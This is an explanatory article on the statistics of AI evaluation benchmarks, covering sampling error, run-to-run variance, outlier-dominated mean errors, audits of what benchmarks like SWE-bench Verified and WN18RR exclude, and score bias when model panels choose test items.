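# Sampling representativeness and outlier sensitivity in AI evaluation benchmarks

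## What a benchmark average tells you

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which people measure and compare AI models. Each question, task or test case in the set is an item. Someone runs the model on every item, a scoring rule turns each response into a number, and the headline score is normally the plain average of those numbers. Where an item has one right answer, the number is 1 or 0, and the average is the share of items the model got right. Where the model has to estimate a quantity, the number is usually the size of its error: how many metres, seconds or dollars lay between its answer and the truth. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call the average of these errors the empirical error:

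empirical error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

Here N is the number of items, and e₁, e₂ and so on are their errors. Every item gets the same weight, 1/N, whether it resembles thousands of real tasks or none.

People usually quote a benchmark score to support a claim about something broader than the benchmark's items, such as skill at programming or mathematics. How well the score supports that claim depends on which tasks the items represent and on whether a few items with very large errors determine the result.

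### From mathematics to thirty problems

Take the claim that a model is good at mathematics. Its target population, meaning all the tasks the claim covers, is something like all the mathematical work that people might hand to a model: calculating, proving, finding the hole in somebody else's proof, choosing a conjecture worth trying, explaining an idea to a student. Nobody has a list of these tasks. Benchmark builders therefore go to a source pool, an existing database, exam, competition or log that does come as a list. (Survey statisticians call it the sampling frame.)

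One popular pool is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students who did very well in an earlier round. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs it as a three-hour paper of 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Proofs belong to a separate nine-hour exam, the USA Mathematical Olympiad, so a benchmark made from AIME papers contains no proof problems. People use AIME problems because they are hard and a computer can mark them. That makes them a convenience sample, meaning items that people use because they were readily available.

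Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a UK government collection of ready-made tests, combines the year's two papers into a benchmark of 30 items and marks each answer right or wrong by comparing numbers. The small OpenAI model gpt-5-nano scored 0.7667, which is 23 problems out of 30. The whole chain then runs like this:

all mathematical work → AIME problems → the 30 problems of 2026 → 23 right → 76.7%

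The pool excludes tasks without a short numerical answer. The contest could have used 30 other problems, and the model might have got 22 or 25 right on another run of the same problems.

### One number, two quantities

The figure of 76.7% can be an estimate of two different things. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is expected performance on the wider set of items that the benchmark is taken to represent, here all AIME-type problems.

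Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy often have the same best estimate, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it has to allow for which items happened to be in the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Sometimes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions is what one wants to know. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) mentions a driving theory test with public questions, where a candidate only needs to be able to answer those questions. A list of famous open problems is similar, since solving one matters whether or not the solver could solve others. Most benchmarks are not like this. Someone reading an AIME score wants to know how well the model would do on problems that are not on the exam.

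Inspect Evals reports a standard error of 0.079 for the 76.7% score. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. This one treats the 30 problems as a random sample, so it applies to generalized accuracy. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 61% to 92%. That interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Calculating the correct one requires more than one run, because a single run doesn't show how much the model's answers vary between attempts.

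### Three ways for the score to be wrong

A benchmark score can differ from a model's true average on the target population of tasks because the sampled items happen to be easier or harder than the population, because the model's results vary between runs, or because the benchmark systematically omits some kinds of task. Adding items affects these errors very differently.

It is easy to underrate how much a benchmark score depends on which questions happen to be drawn. Wang imagines two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, a new set of 100 questions would typically change a model's score by about 5, so a lead of 2 is no evidence that one model is better.

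Scores vary between runs because language models choose their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared 20 runs of each of nine models, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random choices. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest on two small sets of 30 and 40 competition problems. The top of that range is too high for 30 answers that vary independently, because the standard deviation of the score would then be at most about 9 points, and only if the model had a 50% chance of getting each item right. Either something in the runs shifted many answers together, or the 15-point figure describes a wider kind of spread. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is larger than the effect of one problem on a 30-problem test, which is about 3 points.

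Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, put both kinds of chance into one formula by treating a benchmark's questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". Let B be the variance between items, which measures how much the model's probability of success differs from one item to another. Let W be the variance within items, which measures how much its result on the same item changes from run to run. With N items and R runs of each:

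variance of the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy = (B + W/R) / N

variance of the score as an estimate of benchmark accuracy = W / (N × R)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Adding items reduces the contributions of both B and W, since N divides both, while adding runs reduces only the contribution of W. The table shows these effects for a hypothetical model that gets 70% of items right, with B = 0.16 and W = 0.05.

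| Items | Runs of each | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |

Five runs of 100 items cost more answers than one run of 400, and for a claim about new items they buy much less.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. Treating the 495 results per model as independent gave a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99. Models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so the repeats mostly confirmed the first run. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed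 the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

Those percentages apply to a single model's score on one benchmark, at one fairly low randomness setting. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same items, variation between runs was usually the larger part of the noise, so reruns help more with comparisons than with single scores. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted.

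Another caveat is that almost no benchmark is a random sample of problems. Zhou and colleagues took the newest problems on the site, and they call interpreting the result in terms of new problems an idealisation. The AIME benchmark's 30 items are all the AIME problems of 2026, and the larger set they supposedly came from is hypothetical.

Adding more items does not reduce the error caused by systematically omitting a type of problem. Suppose the mathematical work a claim covers is half proofs and half short-answer problems, and a model succeeds on 40% of the proofs and 90% of the short-answer problems. Its true success rate is 65%. A benchmark of only short-answer problems will show something near 90% with 30 items and almost exactly 90% with 30,000. No one could detect the error from the scores alone, and the larger benchmark is worse in one respect because it puts a very narrow interval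 around the wrong number.

Results from MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, show how large such a gap can be in practice. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that the platform retired its competition benchmarks partly because models had come close to full marks and partly over worries that the problems had leaked into training data. MathArena now builds questions from new research papers. On the October 2026 questions that ask only for a final answer, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% and Opus 5.5 scored 79.8%. On the September set, which requires complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, Sol scored 35.8% and Opus 47.2%. These results do not cleanly measure what final-answer questions leave out, because the two sets contain different problems and writing Lean is a separate skill. Still, anyone with only the final-answer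 scores would have picked the wrong model for formal proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* also acknowledges that the platform does not yet cover conjecturing or conveying ideas.

Despite its name, generalized accuracy therefore covers only items similar to those in the benchmark. Broader conclusions need support that a standard error doesn't provide. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat these conclusions as separate inferences. Generalizing to other benchmarks needs evidence that results hold up there, and generalizing to the broad task itself needs an argument that the items capture what people mean by, say, "mathematics".

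### When one item makes the average

When a benchmark marks each item right or wrong, every item has roughly the same effect on the average score. When it measures errors in minutes or dollars, a single large error can determine the average. In an invented example, two models forecast how long ten deliveries will take. Model A is wrong by 1 minute on nine of them and by 91 minutes on the tenth, which was made during a snowstorm. Model B is wrong by 5 minutes every time. Model A's average error is 10 minutes, twice Model B's, even though Model A was more accurate on nine of the ten deliveries.

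| | Errors (minutes) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | nine of 1, one of 91 | 10 | 1 |
| Model B | ten of 5 | 5 | 5 |

B is twice as good by the mean, but A is five times as good by the median, the middle value when the errors are sorted by size. Both summaries are valid, but they suit different purposes. A firm that pays a penalty for every minute of error cares about the total, which is 100 minutes for A and 50 for B, and the mean is that total divided by ten. The median is more useful to a customer who wants to know how far off the forecast for an ordinary order will be. The trimmed mean, which discards a fixed fraction of the lowest and highest values, is one compromise. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) ties the choice of measure to what a large error means in the application: extreme misses should not dominate the evaluation if they are rare anomalies,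 but they deserve a heavier penalty if they are dangerous failures.

Whether the snowstorm is a rare anomaly is a question about sampling, so outlier sensitivity and representativeness need to be considered together. Sampling determines which items are in the benchmark, and averaging determines how much each one affects the score. Let p be the share of snowstorm deliveries in the target population, and suppose each model keeps the same errors as before. A's expected error is then 1 + 90p minutes, and A beats B whenever p is below 4/90, or about 4.4%. The benchmark in effect sets p at 10% because one of its ten deliveries was in a snowstorm.

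If p is 4/90, the two models are equally good on average. About 63% of random ten-item benchmarks would then contain no snowstorm and give A a mean of 1. The others would give A a mean of 10 or more, so no ten-item benchmark could produce the correct mean of 5.

Model A's worst item accounts for 91% of its total error. This is an extreme case, but milder ones occur in real data. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026), the worst tenth of the samples accounted for 39.7% of all absolute error, compared with the roughly 26% expected if errors followed a bell curve around zero. In *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance* (2026), the lowest quarter of the students, 45 people, accounted for 62.1% of one model's total error, so the average error mostly reflects those students.

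When items are scored right or wrong, the effect of any one item on the average is limited. Changing the result on one item moves the average by exactly 1/N, which is 3.3 percentage points on the 30 AIME problems and a tenth of a point on a benchmark of 1,000. An error measured in metres, seconds or dollars has no upper limit, so one item can move the average by any amount. If the snowstorm forecast had been off by 991 minutes, A's mean error would have been 100 minutes, even though the other nine forecasts were within a minute of the truth.

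Pass/fail scoring limits how much one error can affect the average, but someone has to decide what counts as right. If a forecast passes when it is within 2 minutes, A scores 90% and B scores 0%, but if the limit is 5 minutes, A still scores 90% and B scores 100%. Under either rule, A's one failure counts the same whether the forecast was off by 6 minutes or 91.

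## Checking what a database or competition leaves out

To find out which kinds of task are missing from a benchmark, one has to look past the scores at where the items came from and what they had to satisfy to get in. The audit has five steps:

1. Name the target population.
2. Write down every rule that an item had to satisfy, including rules that the source pool imposed before the benchmark's builders arrived.
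3. List the tasks that those rules make impossible to include.
4. Compute the excluded share, the fraction of the target population that could never have entered the benchmark.
5. Ask whether the omitted tasks could change the conclusion.

A task counts as excluded only if it had no chance of being selected. Drawing 500 problems at random from a list of 10,000 leaves out 95% of the list, but the excluded share is zero because every problem could have been drawn. If a rule bars every problem that needs a diagram, those problems count towards the excluded share.

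Benchmark builders often use convenience samples, which are made up of whatever items are easy to get. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 12.3% used only convenience samples and another 27.0% used them in part. Random sampling was used at least in part by 17.1% of the benchmarks, including 7.0% that used no other method. These figures are approximate, because when two reviewers read each of 46 papers as a check, their agreement across all the review's questions was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, up to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that AI companies released on their own. Even a random sample will be narrow if it is drawn from a narrow pool.

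### Code repositories

SWE-bench Verified is a good benchmark to practise on, because its builders documented most of the rules. It tests whether an AI system can fix problems that users reported in real software, and people often quote its scores as evidence of skill at software engineering in general. (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark from a group that tracks AI progress, now labels it "Flawed".)

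Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the items in *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a website where programmers keep their projects in repositories. A user who finds a bug there describes it in an issue. A programmer who fixes it submits the change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python repositories, which they chose for their popularity partly because popular repositories tend to have better tests. They kept a pull request only if maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue and it changed the project's test files. The software also had to install without errors, and at least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it. That left 2,294 items. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 93 professional developers then reviewed a random sample of 1,699 items and removed those with unclear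 descriptions or unsuitable tests, which left 500.

For a claim about software engineering, steps 2 and 3 of the audit come out roughly like this:

| Rule | What it makes impossible to include |
|---|---|
| The code is public | Companies' private code |
| The repository is one of 12 popular Python projects | Other languages, and small or new projects |
| The change resolves a written issue | Work that nobody described in an issue |
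| The change edits tests, and a failing test then passes | Design decisions, code review, most documentation |
| Reviewers found the description clear | Vague requests that the programmer has to clarify first |

The 90,000 pull requests came from only 12 projects, and the selection rules removed more than 97% of them, leaving 2,294 items. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that nearly half of the final 500 items come from a single repository, the web framework Django, and over 80% from five. Bug fixes make up 87% of the items. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the items. Brand and Denain attribute this to the rules, because requiring a merged change with edited tests favours small, isolated bugs, and the human review removed some issues that a programmer with more context might have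 solved.

Newer code benchmarks draw on more repositories, but similar selection rules recur. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) requires evidence of popularity, such as more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), as well as over 10,000 lines of code, a linked issue and edited tests. *SWE-Compass* (2025) was designed to correct the missing task types and skewed mix of languages in earlier benchmarks, but it still requires at least 500 stars and working tests. DeepSWE spreads its 113 newly written tasks over 91 repositories and five languages. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), which describes DeepSWE among other benchmarks, notes that the supply of repositories and the cost of writing and checking tasks still limit such collections.

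Dropping a single rule sometimes shows how much it excluded. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built 32,079 tasks in 20 languages from pull requests with linked issues. They then dropped the requirement of a linked issue and had a model write each task description from the pull request instead. This yielded more than 120,000 additional tasks from repositories that had already supplied some.

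Step 3 is the hardest to do well because missing items are easy to overlook. One approach is to search using a description of the intended use, then change one detail and see whether relevant items become scarce. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this that covers about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. In a search for items about writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. An AI model judged the relevance, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap that wide would be a problem for anyone choosing a model to write Go.

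### Competitions

Competition organisers need problems that contestants can finish in a few hours and markers can grade quickly and consistently, so they favour short, self-contained problems with checkable answers. A benchmark's own documentation omits some of the resulting exclusions. For example, contestants sit the AIME without calculators, so its problem-setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, as Bean and colleagues point out. A high score on AIME problems would not predict performance on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues describe as a weakness of language models. A benchmark builder who reuses the problems inherits this restriction, perhaps without knowing it.

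Results on contest-style problems can differ greatly from results on other work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examines four models that different teams made by training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B further on examples of agents resolving GitHub issues. On SWE-bench Verified, the four scored 27 to 33 percentage points higher than the original model. On 341 self-contained algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.5. Someone with only the LiveCodeBench scores would have concluded that the extra training did almost nothing.

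Someone with only the SWE-bench scores would have made the opposite mistake. Shibaev and colleagues also corrupted one method (a named block of code) in a file from Django, then gave the models the file and the resulting error report. All four were worse than the original model at repairing it, by 5.6 to 33.4 points, even though 46% of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django. The model with the largest drop sometimes failed to follow the instructions, and each model had only one attempt per problem, so small differences mean little. The teams that made the models also reported the SWE-bench scores themselves. Still, a gain of about 30 points on one kind of programming task came with no clear gain on two others.

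### Scientific databases

A scientific database contains what researchers were able to measure, chose to measure and managed to publish. Experiments that failed or were never written up are usually missing. Benchmark builders then add their own selection rules, often because a model needs a minimum amount of data about each entry.

The benchmark ogbl-citation2 tests how well a model predicts which papers a given paper cites, using a database of academic papers. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, found that the benchmark tests models on a 2019 paper only if that paper cites at least six others in the database. This excludes 20.25% of the 2019 papers. Li did not find this rule in any of the published sources searched, and worked it out by comparing the benchmark with the full database.

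In biology, builders often also have to construct negative examples. A database may list the places on proteins where cells attach a particular chemical group, but a benchmark also needs places where they don't. The rule builders use to construct these negative examples determines which ones can appear in the benchmark.

### How much ten benchmarks exclude

The ogbl-citation2 figure is part of a larger audit, for which Li chose ten widely reused benchmarks. They cover filling gaps in databases of facts, predicting links between papers or authors, recommending items to users, and searching text. The full source was available for seven of the ten, and the share excluded ranged from 20% to 99.97%.

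| Benchmark | Unit | Excluded share |
|---|---|---|
| ogbl-citation2 | Papers from 2019 | 20.25% |
| WN18RR | Word meanings | 63.36% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | Search topics | 73.00% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | Search topics | 78.50% |
| YAGO3-10 | Entities, such as people and places | 95.40% |
| Gowalla | User–item pairs | 99.11% |
| Amazon-Book | User–item pairs | 99.97% |

The percentages are shares of different things, so a higher one does not mean a worse benchmark. They are especially high for pairs because the fractions kept are multiplied together. A benchmark that keeps one user in ten and one book in ten keeps only one user-book pair in a hundred. For common programming languages, the popularity threshold that Badertdinov and colleagues use excludes about 80% of repositories but only about 20% of tasks, so the relevant figure depends on whether a claim is about repositories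 or tasks.

For the other three benchmarks, Li could not compute a share. One used a 2013 snapshot of a database that nobody distributes any more, one required outside data on authors, and a company's terms of use restricted access to the raw data for the third. In such cases, an auditor can still report that the share is unknown and explain why.

Five of the ten benchmarks also had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. WN18RR, for instance, inherits its word meanings from an older benchmark called WN18. Li applied WN18's stated rule to the source and compared the result with the actual set. Of the meanings that appeared in either set, only 15% appeared in both. Copying the rules from a paper is therefore not enough for step 2 when the released items are available to check them against.

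When a claim is about all of programming or all of mathematics, there is no full list to count, so the excluded share has to be a rough judgement. A plausible range is often enough for step 5.

### Whether the omitted tasks could reverse the order

Suppose model A leads model B by Δ on the benchmark and by Δ′ on the omitted tasks. Let W now stand for the excluded share, rather than for the variance within items as in Miller's formula. A's lead on the whole target population is a weighted average:

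lead on the target = (1 − W) × Δ + W × Δ′

Let c be the amount by which A's lead drops between the benchmark and the omitted tasks, so that c = Δ − Δ′. Replacing Δ′ with Δ − c gives:

lead on the target = Δ − W × c

The lead disappears when c equals Δ/W. This is Li's break-even value:

c* = |Δ| / W

If the benchmark leader's advantage drops by more than c*, the models rank in the opposite order on the target population. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the lead matters, regardless of which model is called A.

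The MathArena scores show how to use this when W is uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol led Opus 5.5 by 10.6 points on questions that ask for a final answer and trailed it by 11.4 on formal proofs, a drop of 22.0 points. Suppose for simplicity that mathematical work consists only of these two kinds of task and that the scores are comparable. The order reverses when 10.6/W is less than 22.0, that is, when proofs make up more than about 48% of the work. A user who spends a fifth of the time on proofs can therefore conclude that Sol stays ahead without estimating W more exactly.

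Usually nobody has scores for the omitted tasks. In that case, c* is the size of the drop that one would have to rule out, which Li suggests doing by labelling and scoring a sample of those tasks. Without any information about them, even a perfect lead on the benchmark does not show that A is better overall if W is more than one half, because B could succeed on every omitted task while A fails on all of them. W is more than one half for six of the seven benchmarks in the table. Even with an excluded share of 20.25%, A would need a lead of more than about 25 points on the benchmark to be certain of leading overall. Such extreme cases are unlikely, but ruling them out takes evidence or argument from outside the benchmark.

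WN18RR is a rare case where someone could measure the drop. It comes from WordNet, a database that groups English words with a shared meaning into "synsets" and records relations between synsets, such as one thing being a kind of another. Each test query gives a model one synset and a relation, and the model ranks candidates for the synset at the other end. The benchmark covers 41,105 of the 112,199 synsets that have the relevant relations. Because the other 71,094 are still in WordNet, Li could train models on the full set and run the benchmark's 6,266 test queries against both parts.

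The table shows the AUC of two of the models, ConvE and DistMult. AUC here is the share of wrong candidates that a model ranks below the right answer, averaged over queries. The figures for omitted synsets and for all synsets follow from the averages and differences that Li reports.

| Candidates | ConvE | DistMult | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synsets in the benchmark | 0.8980 | 0.9037 | DistMult by 0.0057 |
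| Omitted synsets | 0.9191 | 0.8995 | ConvE by 0.0196 |
| All synsets | 0.9114 | 0.9010 | ConvE by 0.0104 |

DistMult's lead of 0.0057 and the excluded share of 0.634 give a break-even drop of c* = 0.0057/0.634 = 0.0090. In the measured results, DistMult went from leading by 0.0057 to trailing by 0.0196. That is a drop of 0.0057 + 0.0196 = 0.0253, nearly three times the break-even.

This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and Li did not adjust the confidence intervals for making 15 comparisons. Li trained each model five times from different random starting points. DistMult's lead on the benchmark was statistically clear in only two of the five runs, whereas ConvE's lead on all synsets was clear in every run. The omitted synsets are also rarer, with about half appearing in only one training relation, compared with 8% of those in the benchmark. When Li reweighted the omitted synsets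 to match the benchmark's mix of rare and common ones, the reversal disappeared, and DistMult led by 0.0034, which was not statistically clear. Which model comes out ahead therefore depends on whether the claim is meant to cover rare words as they actually occur in WordNet.

### Scores without a break-even

The result also depends on the measure. Researchers usually compare models on WN18RR by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each query 1 if the right answer is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and then averages the scores. By this measure, DistMult led ConvE both on the benchmark's synsets and on all synsets.

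Mean reciprocal rank has no break-even value when a rule removes candidates from within each query. The right answer's rank in the full list depends on how many wrong candidates from both parts are above it, and the reciprocal of that rank is not an average of the reciprocal ranks for the two parts. Li proves this with an invented example of two queries. The middle columns give the number of wrong candidates each model places above the right answer.

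| Model | Query 1 (kept, omitted) | Query 2 (kept, omitted) | Score on kept | Score on omitted | Score on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/5 |

A is better than B on the kept candidates and on the omitted ones, but worse on all of them together. Li also constructs another model that has the same two leads over B but is better than B overall. The two leads therefore cannot determine which model is better overall, and no threshold based on them can work.

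This problem does not arise when a rule removes whole items, as happens in most tests of language models. Each remaining item keeps its score, and c* is valid for any measure that averages over items, including mean reciprocal rank.

### When the order survives

A common reply to worries about omitted tasks is that they affect all models about equally, so the ranking stays right even if the scores are wrong. There is good evidence that this often happens. Li found no clear reversal in 14 of 15 pairs on WN18RR. Li also compared the order of 276 pairs of AI systems on SWE-bench Verified and on the 1,699 reviewed items it came from. Only two pairs changed order, and random subsets of the same size would typically change between zero and six. In a benchmark about which drugs act on which proteins, every model scored lower on negative examples that a rule had excluded, but the two trained models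 kept their order.

The SWE-bench comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger set comes from the same 12 Python repositories and contains only merged changes with issues and tests. Comparing the two sets shows how the final human review affected the ranking, but it provides no information about private code, other languages or design work. A test set rebuilt by the original procedure has the same limitation, because the procedure excludes the same kinds of tasks.

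Model rankings have sometimes changed when researchers looked at a different kind of task. Li cites earlier work on the chemical groups that cells attach to proteins, in which an apparent improvement to a model became a disadvantage in seven of eight tasks after researchers reconstructed the negative examples. Shibaev and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 23.0% to 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified but loses by 43.5% to 60.2% at finishing a half-written Django method. They call this reversal suggestive rather than definitive because it involves one pair of models. Diddee and colleagues found that models at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom when asked to complete passages about the same religion.

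Shibaev and colleagues conclude that benchmark rankings are fairly dependable between weak, middling and strong models, but brittle between models with similar scores. By the break-even formula, larger leads are harder to reverse. If the benchmark leaves out half the target population, a 30-point lead reverses overall only if it falls by more than 60 points on the missing half, while a 2-point lead reverses if it falls by just over 4. The Qwen example is a reason for caution about larger leads too, because the benchmark lead there was 16 points.

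Many decisions do not depend on a ranking. For example, someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised needs to know how often it fails, because even the best model available for proofs may get most of them wrong.

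## Checking whether models helped choose the test items

A fixed rule, such as a minimum number of references, excludes the same items whichever models people later test. Many recent benchmarks add a rule that depends on model results. Their builders run a panel of models on every candidate item and keep the items that some or most of the panel get wrong, so each model's results affect which items stay.

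Benchmark developers use models to choose items so that a test stays hard enough to separate strong models. By the first half of 2024, most leading models scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GPT-4o was only 1 point ahead of GPT-4-Turbo. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four answered correctly. GPT-4o's lead grew to 9 points on the new test, but the filter was not the only cause, because the team also added new questions and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten.

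A filtered subset can widen the gaps between coding systems' scores in the same way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from 87.2% to 99.4% for eleven systems on 642 tasks. On a Hard split of 51 tasks, chosen partly because models had failed them, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than Sonnet 5 on the full set (94.9% to 93.2%) but lower on the Hard split (58.8% to 88.2%). Gemini may be weaker on hard tasks, but the result could also depend on which models' failures were used to choose the 51 tasks.

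Some filters are much stricter than others. *KMMMU* (2026), a test made from Korean exam questions, kept only questions that four models all missed. *ARCH-B* (2026) started from machine-generated questions and kept those that at most two of four models got right. According to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), the programming tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard are ones that fewer than half of the models solve, that need more than two software libraries, and that have longer solutions than average. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked experts for very hard academic questions and rejected any that leading models could answer.

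| Benchmark | Candidates | Passed the filter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KMMMU* | 68,214 | 3,466 | 5% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 1,140 | 148 | 13% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | over 70,000 attempts | about 13,000 | under 19% |
| *ARCH-B* | 2,200 | 1,013 | 46% |

The *KMMMU* figure includes the removal of duplicates. Human reviewers later cut Humanity's Last Exam to 2,500 questions.

### How identical models get different scores

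In an invented example, models A and B each have a 50% chance of answering any item correctly. Someone runs both on 1,000 items and keeps the 500 or so that A failed.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | about 50% | about 50% |
| Items A failed, stored answers | 0% | about 50% |
| Items A failed, new answers | about 50% | about 50% |

The models are equally good, and the 500 items are no harder than the rest. A's score of 0% comes entirely from using the same answers both to choose the items and to grade the model.

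Repeated runs by Zhou and colleagues showed that real models are more consistent than this. Suppose instead that A always solves 400 of the 1,000 items, always fails another 400, and has an even chance on the remaining 200. The filter keeps the 400 that A always fails and about 100 of the 200. On a new run, A gets about 50 of those 500 right, or 10%. If B has the same profile but its strengths and weaknesses are unrelated to A's, it still scores about 50%. Running A again removes the bad luck from its score, but most of the items are still ones it always fails.

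Humanity's Last Exam shows both effects. Its first published scores were very low, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%, which Phan and colleagues call "partially by design". They attribute the nonzero scores to models answering inconsistently from run to run, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Models did well enough to block the question in more than 80% of the logged attempts, so the low scores don't mean that models failed nearly everything experts could ask.

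### What a vote costs the model that casts it

The audit by Li that measured excluded shares under fixed rules also covers model panels. It starts by showing algebraically that replacing an outside model on the panel with model M can never raise M's score on its stored answers. The replacement changes whether an item is included only if the other members leave the item exactly at the threshold and the two models disagree about it. When that happens, the benchmark either gains an item that M got wrong or loses one that M got right.

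Let x be the number of items that come in, y the number that go out, s M's score before the change, and K the number of items after it. Then:

penalty = (x × s + y × (1 − s)) / K

No term can be negative. Suppose the benchmark had 200 items and M got 80 right, or 40%. If 10 items that M gets wrong are added and 6 that it got right are removed, M has 74 right out of 204, or 36.3%, a penalty of 3.7 points.

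Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels from stored results and applying the published rules. On BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 points in a panel of 8 models and 0.39 points in a panel of 96. Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, the penalty fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with 8 models to 1.03 with 64. Votes from a model's relatives, such as other Llama models for a Llama model, added between 0.25 and 1.26 points to the penalty on MMLU, and this addition did not shrink as the model's own penalty did.

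BigCodeBench has a detailed prompt format and a shorter one, so Li could use models' answers to one format to choose the test items and grade the models on their answers to the other. With 8 models on the panel, members lost 1.24 points on the answers that weren't used to choose items, compared with 4.05 on those that were. Across panel sizes from 4 to 64, about a third of the penalty carried over to the answers that weren't used. Rerunning the same prompt might preserve more of the penalty, since a model is more likely to repeat a mistake when the wording is identical, but the archives held only one run per format.

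Non-voting models can also score slightly lower when many of the voting models come from their line. Li compared eight-model panels with four members from one line, such as Qwen, to panels with only one. On the items chosen by the concentrated panels, the line's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower relative to similar models (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The disadvantage was statistically clear for six of the seven lines, all except Mistral, and was always below the one-point threshold that Li had set in advance for a material effect.

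A difference of less than a point can still change which of two near-tied models ranks higher. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rebuilt five benchmarks from the items that least favoured any one model family. In four of the benchmarks, near-tied models swapped ranks more often than on comparable random subsets, although the overall rankings stayed stable.

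### What happens to the ranking

Filtering test items with models dates back at least to SWAG, a 2018 test of common sense. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied its side effects in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by filtering four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filter models left harder items, but the ranking of the tested models depended on which model was the filter. Models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly. On one test, most scores were between 80% and 90% before filtering, and all were below about 45% after filtering with the strongest model. All the models then scored so close together, just above chance, that a few lucky answers were enough to change the ranking.

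Li found a similar pattern in MMLU-Pro, which retains 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions. Among 75 systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order when scored on the retained questions instead of all of MMLU. With random subsets of the same size, only 16 to 39 pairs changed order. But most of the changes involved weak systems. Those that scored below 40% on all of MMLU got 24% to 27% of the retained questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the 1 to 8 expected by chance.

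None of the 261 changes was a statistically clear reversal. Li found 36 clear reversals only after adding 79 systems that other developers had built from the panel's models. In all 36, the system that dropped was descended from Llama-2, the model family that had four of the panel's eight votes. BigCodeBench-Hard had no clear reversals, and about as many pairs changed order as would be expected with a random subset of the same size.

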